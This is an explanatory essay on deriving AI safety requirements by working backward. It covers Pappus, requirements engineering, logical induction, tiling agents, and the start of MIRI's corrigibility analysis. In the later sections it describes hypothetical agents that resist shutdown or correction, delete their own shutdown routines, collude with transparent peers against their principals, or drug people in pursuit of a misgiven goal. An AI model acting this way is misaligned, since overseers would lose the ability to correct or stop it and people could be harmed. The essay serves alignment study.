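# Working backward from an assumed aligned AI system to its design requirements

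## How a search can start from the finished system

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. In much of this work, researchers train a model, observe how it behaves, and change the training when they dislike what they see. In some of it, they work backward instead. They suppose that a safe system already exists, ask what must be true of it, and look for a design that meets those conditions.

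Suppose an AI agent runs a company's computer network and always stops when an engineer tells it to. The line that carries the order must still be open when the engineer sends it, but an agent with control of the whole network could have closed that line long before. Unless the line stayed open by luck, the reason must lie in the agent's aims. Closing it either would not have helped the agent achieve those aims or would have made them harder to achieve. Assuming that the agent stops when told to therefore gives a condition on what it is trying to achieve, before anyone has chosen a program or a training method.

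A desideratum (plural desiderata) is a property that researchers want the finished system to have, stated before any design exists. One example is "stops when told to." A desideratum becomes a requirement when it is precise enough for someone to show whether a given design meets it. "Stops when told to" is not yet that precise, because it doesn't specify who can give the order, how quickly the agent must stop, or whether a copy on another company's machines must stop too.

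### Pappus on analysis and synthesis

The classic description of the method concerns geometry. Pappus of Alexandria wrote it in the early fourth century, in Book VII of his *Mathematical Collection*, and MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry* gives the passage in English. In analysis, the geometer treats the thing sought "as if it were already done", asks what it could have resulted from, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching something already known. In synthesis, the geometer starts from that known thing and proves or constructs each step in the opposite order until reaching the thing sought.

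The idea is older than Pappus. More than six centuries before him, Aristotle compared practical deliberation with geometrical analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis*. In deliberation, a person who wants something works back from it to something he already knows how to do. Another tradition held that Plato discovered the method. The sixteenth-century algebraist François Viète repeats this tradition in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis and Synthesis* includes with other early definitions.

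Pappus distinguished two kinds of analysis. In theoretical analysis, the geometer seeks a truth by assuming that a proposition holds and deriving its consequences. If the chain ends in a known truth, reversing it gives the proof; if it ends in a falsehood, the proposition is false. In problematical analysis, the geometer seeks a construction, such as a triangle with sides of given lengths, and the chain should end in something the geometer can already produce. Pappus added that if the chain ends in something impossible, the original problem is impossible too. For the books on his list up to the *Conics* of Apollonius, he also counted the *diorismi*, which are statements in advance of when, how and in how many ways a problem can be solved. For instance, three lengths make a triangle only if any two together exceed the third.

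The search for a safe AI system is problematical in Pappus's sense because its goal is to build something, though it usually raises theoretical questions along the way.

### A puzzle worked in both directions

In *How to solve it*, a problem-solving handbook first published in 1945, the mathematician George Polya (2020) illustrates the method with a puzzle. Someone at a river has a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail, both unmarked, and has to bring back exactly six quarts of water.

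Most people start by pouring. They soon get five quarts, by filling the nine-quart pail and emptying as much as they can into the four-quart one, and after that they try things at random. Polya starts from the goal, with six quarts in the nine-quart pail and nothing in the other, and looks for the step just before it. The nine-quart pail could have been full if there was a way to pour off exactly three quarts, which is possible if the four-quart pail already holds one. So the solver now needs a single quart. It can be in either pail, because a quart in the nine-quart pail can be poured into the four-quart one and the nine-quart pail refilled from the river. The search can end here because the solver knows how to get one quart, by filling the nine-quart pail and pouring off four quarts twice (9 − 4 − 4 = 1).

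The synthesis is the same chain in the order of action:

| Action | Nine-quart pail | Four-quart pail |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 0 |
| Pour into the small pail until it is full | 5 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 5 | 0 |
| Pour into the small pail until it is full | 1 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 1 | 0 |
| Pour the last quart into the small pail | 0 | 1 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 1 |
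| Pour into the small pail until it is full | 6 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 6 | 0 |

Carrying out the table takes patience and no ideas. The invention all went into the analysis.

Each backward step here looked for a situation that would lead to the next one, but other situations might lead there too. For example, six quarts can also come from emptying a full small pail into a large pail that holds two quarts. That route also works, but it takes more pouring. If the one-quart idea had failed, the solver could have concluded only that this one route didn't work.

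Proving that a puzzle has no solution takes a chain of conditions that *every* solution would have to meet. *Water Bucket Conundrum*, a problem from NCTM, the American association of mathematics teachers, provides an example. Buckets of four and nine gallons can measure every whole number of gallons from 0 to 13, but buckets of four and ten gallons can't measure five. To see why, suppose one of them holds five gallons and work backward. Filling a bucket leaves four or ten gallons in it, emptying it leaves none, and pouring from one to the other until one is full or empty turns even amounts into even amounts. An odd amount now therefore requires an odd amount one step earlier, and so on back to the start. But both buckets start empty, and zero is even, so five gallons is impossible.

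### Why a backward chain can mislead

An equation brings out a difficulty that Pappus passed over. Find a number x such that √x = x − 2. Suppose that there is one, and square both sides:

x = x² − 4x + 4

x² − 5x + 4 = 0

(x − 1)(x − 4) = 0

So x is 1 or 4. When x = 4, both sides of the original equation equal 2. When x = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so 4 is the only solution.

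The algebra is correct. Equal numbers have equal squares, but so do 1 and −1, so squaring can't always be reversed. Being 1 or 4 is a *necessary* condition for solving this equation, because every solution must be one of those numbers. It is not a *sufficient* condition, because a number can meet it without being a solution. A condition that is both necessary and sufficient is met by exactly the solutions. Here, "x = (x − 2)², and x is at least 2" is such a condition, since a square root is never negative.

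Polya calls a step convertible when exactly the same objects satisfy the old condition and the new one. A step to a wider condition lets in false solutions, as squaring did. A step to a narrower condition loses true ones. For example, dividing x² = 3x by x keeps the solution x = 3 but loses x = 0. Polya warns that someone who takes both kinds of step in one chain may lose track of the original problem completely. In his paraphrase of Pappus, the steps can be reversed "provided that all our derivations are convertible", but he admits that he added this proviso, which is not in the Greek.

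The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Mathematics* (2011) describes the problem in modern terms. The deductions in an analysis have the form "if x, then y", but reversing them requires "x if and only if y". Jaakko Hintikka and Unto Remes argued in 1974 that the Greek word translated as "consequences" means something looser, things that go together, so Pappus was not claiming that deductions run both ways. Other readers keep "consequences" and reply that this problem is why a synthesis is needed, since it tests whether the steps reverse. According to the encyclopedia, the two readings may both be right. The point about testing is the more useful one for anyone applying the method.

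A proof of impossibility needs valid deductions in only one direction. If assuming that something exists leads to a contradiction, it does not exist, whether or not the steps reverse. For a construction, the steps must reverse. A list of necessary conditions for a safe AI system can therefore rule designs out, but it cannot certify one, however long and correct the list is. A design might meet every condition and still be unsafe, just as x = 1 satisfies the quadratic but not the original equation.

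### What engineers add: the environment

Software engineers have their own account of what the way back must look like. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), and Zave writes that their framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, takes its definitions from that paper. A requirement there is a property that the customer wants the environment to have, the environment being the part of the world that matters to the project. Domain knowledge consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour that programmers can implement directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

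E, S ⊢ R

which means that from the facts about the environment (E) and the specification (S) together, one can deduce the requirement (R).

His example is a lift. The requirement is that when someone on a higher floor calls the lift, the car rises to that floor and stops there. The controlling computer cannot move the car itself. It can only set the direction of a motor, switch the motor on and off, and read sensors in the shaft, so the engineer needs facts about how the car and sensors behave. With the motor on and set upward, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. It cannot skip a floor. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels 8 more inches after the motor goes off. The specification is then short: set the motor upward, switch it on, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and switch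 the motor off. Given those facts, a program that does this stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Meeting the requirement depends on both the program and the facts. Without the program, the lift would not move, and in a shaft where the car travels 20 inches after the motor goes off, the same program would stop it almost a foot too high.

Jackson also describes a wish for a lift that cancels a passenger's request for a floor if that passenger gets out early. No program can fulfil this wish with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. This is an impossible ending of the kind Pappus described, except that it depends on the equipment, which the customer can pay to change.

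*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), lists three repairs for a failed deduction: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. In their railway crossing example, the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower it when an approaching train is 200 metres away. That works if the gate comes down within 10 seconds and trains stay below 20 metres per second. If trains on this line reach 30 metres per second, the engineers can start lowering the gate at a little over 300 metres, the railway can impose a speed limit, or everybody can accept that the gate won't always be down in time. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler also ask whether drivers already on the tracks will have time to get clear. Even if the deduction is sound, a car can still be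 in the train's path, because the requirement concerns only the gate, while the goal behind it is that nobody gets hurt.

A valid deduction can also rest on a false assumption. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde considers a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up. This relies on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator to leave. But the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't intend to leave. To catch such cases, van Lamsweerde recommends a form of analysis that starts from a failure instead of the desired result. The designer supposes that an assumption is false and works back to what would make it false, until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely they are.

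His real-world case is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. He says its braking logic may have rested on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the wheels skid on a film of water. The accident report, hosted by the University of Bielefeld, gives a more complicated account. The spoilers and thrust reversers did not deploy until the shock absorbers compressed, and the left landing gear touched down nine seconds after the right, 1,525 metres from the runway threshold. The wheel brakes depended on the rotation of the wheels. In both accounts, the logic relied on a sign of being on the ground that came late.

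For AI, the weak term may be S. Godfrey and colleagues remark that with learned systems the specification also becomes informal. A lift programmer writes down what the controller will do, whereas the developers of a trained model choose data and a training procedure and must then find out by experiment what the result does.

### Ideal agents and the possible endings

Theorists often fill that gap with an idealised agent whose behaviour follows from a definition. An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Say that a delivery robot gives a fast delivery 10, a slow one 8 and a failed one 0. The motorway brings a fast delivery nine times in ten and otherwise a failure, and the back road always brings a slow delivery:

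Motorway: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Back road: 1.0 × 8 = 8

The robot takes the motorway. To reason backward, we assume instead that the robot reliably takes the back road, and write u for the utility of a fast delivery. Then 0.9u must be less than 8, so u must be below about 8.9. The inference also holds in the other direction, since any u below that value makes the robot take the back road. This turns a wish about behaviour into a condition on a number, which explains much of the model's appeal to people who work backward. However, a trained system may contain no such numbers, and then a result about the ideal agent needs a further argument before it applies to that system.

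Alignment researchers have worked backward from a range of assumed systems: a reasoner with sensible beliefs about mathematics it has not yet proved, an agent that tolerates correction and shutdown (called corrigibility), a model that honestly reports what it knows, and a system that comes with a proof of its safety. Some start from a finished safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and ask what evidence it would need. The search may end in a construction, which is a specified design, algorithm or training method that researchers propose as meeting the requirements. It may end in a proof that the requirements cannot all be met together, in which case the researchers have to give one up or change the setting. Or it may stall at a condition that nobody can build to, test, or show to be impossible. Pappus did not allow for a stall, since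 his chains of reasoning always end at something the geometer can already draw or something nobody could draw.

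## Reasoning about unproved mathematics and about one's successors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, spent much of the 2010s working backward from ideal reasoners. Its researchers imagined an AI system far more capable than its makers, one that could study and rewrite its own program, and asked how it would have to reason for people to rely on it. They produced two lists of desirable properties, one for a reasoner that must hold beliefs about mathematical statements before it can prove them, and another for an agent that must decide whether to hand over to a successor as capable as itself.

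They thought a safe advanced agent would need both kinds of reasoning, because programs are mathematical objects. A program's code and input determine what it will do, but an agent often has to act before it could run the program to the end. A new version of the agent is such a program. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, argue that scientists will find it easier to make such a system reliable if they can relate its shortcuts to an ideal method that provably works. In their view, neither existing ideal is adequate, because formal logic handles self-reference badly and probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logic. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces *Vingean Reflection* by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why reasoning about successors matters. Self-improving agents may far surpass human intelligence, so the first agent's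 reasoning about its future versions has to be reliable. Otherwise, a property its makers carefully built in may be lost the first time the agent rewrites itself.

### Uncertainty about logic

Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. They could find out with a long enough calculation, but not by observing the outside world. Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Only someone who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs can do this. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

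With no agreed solution to aim at, the people who worked on it listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such desiderata. These are the main ones:

| Desideratum | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Computability | A program can work out the probabilities and refine them over time |
| Coherence in the limit | After unlimited thinking, the probabilities obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 |
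| Approximate coherence | Long before that, the probabilities of statements that exclude each other add up to no more than about 1 |
| Statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, a statement's probability matches how often similar statements are true |
| Calibration | About 80% of the statements at 80% are true |
| Non-dogmatism | No probability sticks at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof |
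| Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones |
| Inexploitability | Nobody can in practice win unlimited money from the reasoner by clever betting |
| Gaifman inductivity | As the reasoner checks more and more cases of a true general statement, its confidence in the statement approaches 1 |
| Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use |
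| Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its thinking to the questions on which a decision depends |

### The Sawin–Demski result

No reasoner can have all of these properties. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found the conflict at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their proof in *New report* (2014). They showed that a computable method whose confidence in every true Π₁ statement goes to 1 will, under some further plausible conditions, come to disbelieve some true Π₂ statements. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number x has a given property", where a program can check each x. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every number x there is a number y that stands in a given relation to it", where a program can check each pair.

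The conflict follows from a short argument. Suppose a program gives each sentence a probability every day, these probabilities converge to coherent values, and the probability of every true Π₁ sentence converges to 1. Logicians can build sentences that refer to themselves, so let φ be a sentence that is true exactly when, for every whole number k ≥ 1, the probability of φ is below 1/k on some day after day k.

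If φ were false, then for some k its probability would stay at 1/k or higher on every day after day k. The statement that it does so would be a true Π₁ sentence, so the probability of that statement would go to 1. Since the statement contradicts φ, the probability of φ would have to go to 0, which is impossible if it stays at 1/k or higher. So φ is true. Its probability therefore drops below 1/k for every k, and since the probabilities converge, it converges to 0. The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false without having a disproof, which non-dogmatism forbids.

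The designer therefore has to drop at least one of computability, Gaifman inductivity, non-dogmatism and even a weak form of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman inductivity. Their reasoner learns to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic will find none, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic contains no contradiction.

### One criterion in place of a list

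Garrabrant and colleagues then made a single desideratum, inexploitability, precise enough to be a requirement. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. This standard is too strict for real reasoners, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited how much computing the bookmaker can do.

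The scheme treats a sentence's probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 75% on day n, it will buy or sell shares in that sentence for 75 cents that day. A slow theorem-prover adds sentences to a list as it proves them. A trader is a program that each day produces a rule for how much of each sentence to buy or sell at the current prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

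A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling the sentences true or false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and on day 20 the theorem-prover proves the statement. The trader could never have lost more than $10. After the proof, each share it buys for 50 cents is worth a dollar, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and these prices fail the criterion.

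The digits of π are a harder case. Take a sequence of positions so far out that nobody can calculate their digits in a reasonable time, and for each position take the sentence that its digit is a 7. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these sentences at 15 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle that digit, and then sell another. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, the trader pays out an average of 10 cents per share and keeps 5. It never has more than one share outstanding, so its risk stays small, and it can wait as long as it needs to because the criterion sets no deadline. Prices that stay at 15 cents therefore fail the criterion, as do prices that stay at 5 cents, because another trader can profit by buying. As the sequence continues, the price of each new sentence has to approach 10 cents and stay there until the theorem-prover settles the digit, when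 it moves to $1 or zero. This assumes that no efficient trader can find a pattern in which of these digits are 7s.

The other desiderata follow in much the same way. To prove that logical inductors have some property, suppose that the prices lack it and describe a trader who would profit. If the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents a share each time by buying low and selling high, so prices must settle. For coherence, suppose the theorem-prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, but their prices are stuck at 20 and 30 cents. A trader could buy ten shares of each for $5 and hold shares worth at least $10, without knowing which sentence is true or what either is about.

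Non-dogmatism has the neatest proof. Suppose the price of a sentence falls to zero although no disproof exists. A trader buys one share at 50 cents or less, one at 25 cents or less, one at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It spends at most a dollar in total but eventually holds arbitrarily many shares. Since the sentence is never disproved, there is always a labelling under which each share pays $1, so the trader's possible winnings are unbounded.

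Logical inductors also assign high probabilities to some statements before they are proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run, with no general proof that its outputs are always among these three. Running it on any single input would eventually prove the claim for that input. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, by day n, gives the claim about the nth input a probability close to 1, however long the run would take.

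Sentences about the prices themselves require an extra condition on traders. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 49 cents a share is worth a dollar, and at 50 it is worth nothing. If a trader could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 up, it would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the amount a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do nothing at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge on 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they fall on.

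### How the algorithm sets prices, and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues give a three-part construction that meets the criterion. The first part merges traders from a list that contains every efficient trader into one large trader, adding one more each day, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. The second scales down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget.

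The third part sets the day's prices. It looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, however the sentences turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The argument uses an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only what already costs a full dollar and sells only what already costs nothing. The program then searches by brute force for a close enough approximation to them. Over all time, the merged trader makes less than a dollar. Because it contains a fixed fraction of every efficient trader, it would exploit the prices if any of them could,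 so none can.

The algorithm was designed to meet only computability and inexploitability, but it provably meets ten more of the seventeen desiderata. It fails on efficiency and decision rationality. Two others remain open, including the ability to give sensible answers to questions with impossible premises.

The paper describes its algorithm as "not intended for practical use". It gives no formula for the running time, which depends on how one lists the traders, but the algorithm is clearly slow. To check a single candidate set of prices, the program values the day's orders under every way of labelling their sentences true or false. Thirty sentences have more than a billion labellings, and the program may try a great many candidates before one passes.

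There is also no general way to tell how long to wait for good beliefs. No program can take a sentence and a margin and report a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. A related theorem, which matters more for applying the criterion, shows that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its first billion days of beliefs could be nonsense. A proof can therefore show that a design meets the criterion, as it does for this one, but no amount of watching a system run could show whether the system meets it.

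### An agent that must approve its successor

The list of requirements for successors is shorter. The agent should be able to approve a successor at least as capable as itself, but only when the successor will serve the same goals and keep the same safeguards, including obedience to shutdown. Each successor should be able to approve its own successor on the same terms. And the agent should not have to predict what the successor will do. This last requirement is the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could foresee every move of a cleverer successor would already be as clever, so it has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor works.

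Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" means that the design repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor. The agents in the draft act on proofs. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, such an agent trusts later agents because it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

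Let T be the axioms the first agent reasons from, and let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ from T". The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof from T that the action is safe. Now it considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.

1. If the successor takes some action b, it has found a proof that b is safe. So □(b is safe).
2. The first agent can't foresee which action b will be. It must therefore show that b is safe whatever b turns out to be.
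3. All it knows about b is that a proof of b's safety exists. So for every b, it needs to prove from T that □(b is safe) → b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.
5. Hence T proves "b is safe" for every action b, including poisoning a reservoir.

If T is at all useful as a test of safety, the agent cannot complete step 3, so it has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

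Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. This looks wrong at first, since "if there is a proof of it, it's true" seems a harmless thing to believe about any sentence. To prove the theorem, assume that T proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be a self-referential sentence that is equivalent, in T, to □ψ → φ. Reasoning in T, suppose □ψ. Then there is a proof of □ψ → φ. There is also a proof of □ψ, because T can verify proofs. Combining them gives a proof of φ, so □φ holds, and φ follows by the assumption. T has therefore proved □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it has also proved ψ. T can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

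*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) treats the theorem as a security hole. If a system's policy is to accept any claim that would be correct once accepted, an attacker can look for a dangerous claim that acceptance would make true, and the system will have to accept it.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons from T₅ can approve a successor that reasons from T₄. But each successor has a weaker theory than its predecessor, and the sequence ends at T₀. Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which an agent that reasons from any one of them can approve a successor that reasons from the next, though each successor's theory is still weaker.

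Fallenstein worked out another scheme, in which an agent and its successors all share one theory. The theory has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom fixes, and its axioms imply that if κ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. An agent that relies on its successor's proof about κ therefore gets the conclusion only for κ − 1, so the scheme works only for goals where that slightly weaker conclusion is good enough.

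An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares discuss an agent whose goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It can press the button now, or leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the successor will make sure the button is pressed. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares didn't expect real systems to act on formal proofs alone. They studied proof-based agents because they knew of no better formal model in which an agent trusts a successor it can't predict.

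The first analysis therefore ended in an impossibility, and the ways round it each weaken something on the list.

### How far the self-trust of logical inductors helps

Löb's theorem is about proof, which is all or nothing. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it has no counterpart for probabilities, and logical induction later supplied a worked example. It has a self-trust theorem, which comes roughly to this:

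P_now(φ, on condition that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

A logical inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95%, is at least 95%, with an error that shrinks over time. This holds even if the inductor now considers φ unlikely. Nothing like step 5 follows, because the theorem gives the inductor no grounds to believe φ unless it expects to become confident of φ later.

The theorem also allows sensible exceptions. Let φ be a sentence that is true if and only if a logical inductor's later probability for it is below 50%. Given that this later probability is exactly 50%, φ is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near zero. Given only that it is extremely close to 50%, on an unknown side, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 50%.

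*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists strong trust in one's own reasoning among the main consequences of the criterion. This is of limited help with the successor problem. The theorem covers beliefs, but a successor could judge every fact correctly and still pursue other goals, so an agent choosing one also needs to know what it will do with its beliefs. The theorem applies to the same algorithm after more computing time, while a self-improving agent would want to approve new designs. It also holds only in the long run, with no usable bound on how long that is.

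### Later work on belief and trust

A later result on unproved mathematics deals with "trolling", in which someone feeds true theorems to a naive reasoner in a carefully chosen order to push its belief in some other sentence up and down without end. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a defence by Sam Eisenstat. The reasoner treats the theorems it learns as successive draws from a process that picks each sentence with a fixed positive probability and rejects any draw that contradicts earlier ones. Whatever it has learned so far, the next draw has at least that fixed probability of being the disputed sentence, so its belief in the sentence can't fall below that probability unless the sentence is refuted. The reasoner's beliefs also converge to a coherent distribution.

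*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a new approach to trust that does not use proofs. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. It studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In the paper's example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying looks like a $10 loss. An agent that decides afresh after seeing heads will refuse, so its earlier self would have preferred to modify it. An updateless agent pays, so its earlier self has no reason to modify it.

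Their first theorem shows that an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and earns the same reward. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation has no later self to trust, so the result sidesteps the Vingean principle.

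A more realistic agent makes each choice as it comes up, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice and won't remember the first press when it makes the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. To prove a theorem about this agent, Demski and colleagues assume that it never falls into such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try to replace it with narrower ones, including a "faith" that the agent will choose well when one choice depends on another. They say that theorems of this kind are still far from yielding significant practical advice. For now, progress seems to have stopped at the condition that the agent's separate choices fit together.

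*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers agents that adopt a change to themselves only after it passes a check. It uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions to show that self-reference opens a gap in such checks, which no better measure of performance can close. The gap does close if the agent must choose from a finite set of proposals and evaluate each within a fixed limit.

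Löb's theorem can also support trust. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. One of them searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This is because a proof of cooperation would make them cooperate, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, then implies that a short enough proof exists for both to find. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, warns that agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.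 It presents logical induction as one way to go beyond such programs, for which a statement either has a proof within the limit or doesn't.

### Influence on trained models

None of this work describes a trained model built to satisfy the logical induction criterion or a tiling theorem, and there is little sign that either has shaped how developers train models. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment that would take a narrow domain and a set of very simple traders, use standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices, and check whether the result respects logical patterns. The literature on self-improving AI still cites the tiling draft, for instance in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but a citation is weak evidence that the draft influenced a design.

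Researchers who build self-modifying systems can avoid the question of self-trust by keeping the means of checking results outside the system. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent may change its own tools and working methods but not the checker. A problem counts as solved only when a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof, so no version of the agent has to show that the next one is reliable. Amin's proposal in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* is closer to the tiling agents. It requires each change that a program makes to itself to carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes.

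Both approaches need an exactly defined property. For the Lean agent, it is the correctness of a proof. Nobody has an equally exact definition of safety for the next version of a general-purpose agent.

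## An agent that accepts being switched off

Stopping on command seems like a small enough part of safety to define exactly. Three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to define it in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). They assumed that a very capable agent cooperates when its programmers correct it, and asked what such an agent must be trying to achieve.

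They expected programmers to get an agent's goals wrong the first time and to need to change them later. An expected-utility maximiser has a reason to prevent that. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it expects fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so it will resist even without a separate wish to survive. It may understand that its programmers meant to ask for something else, but it judges the change by its current goal. Writing a shutdown routine into its code would not be enough. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, points out that an agent that can edit its own code would have a reason to delete the routine.

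### Four marks and five desiderata

Soares and colleagues first describe a corrigible agent in broad terms. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell the programmers about them. It also preserves their power to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

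Nobody could check a design against these marks, because words such as "manipulate" have no exact definition. The paper therefore narrows the question to one kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down, and one kind of agent, an expected-utility maximiser. What remains is to find the right utility function. It has to satisfy at least five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
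2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The last one keeps the problem from being trivial, since a computer that nobody ever turned on would satisfy the rest.

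Soares and colleagues considered two shortcuts and rejected both. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction, and assume they can correct any alarming behaviour by showing it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would also resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy them, and the programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction.

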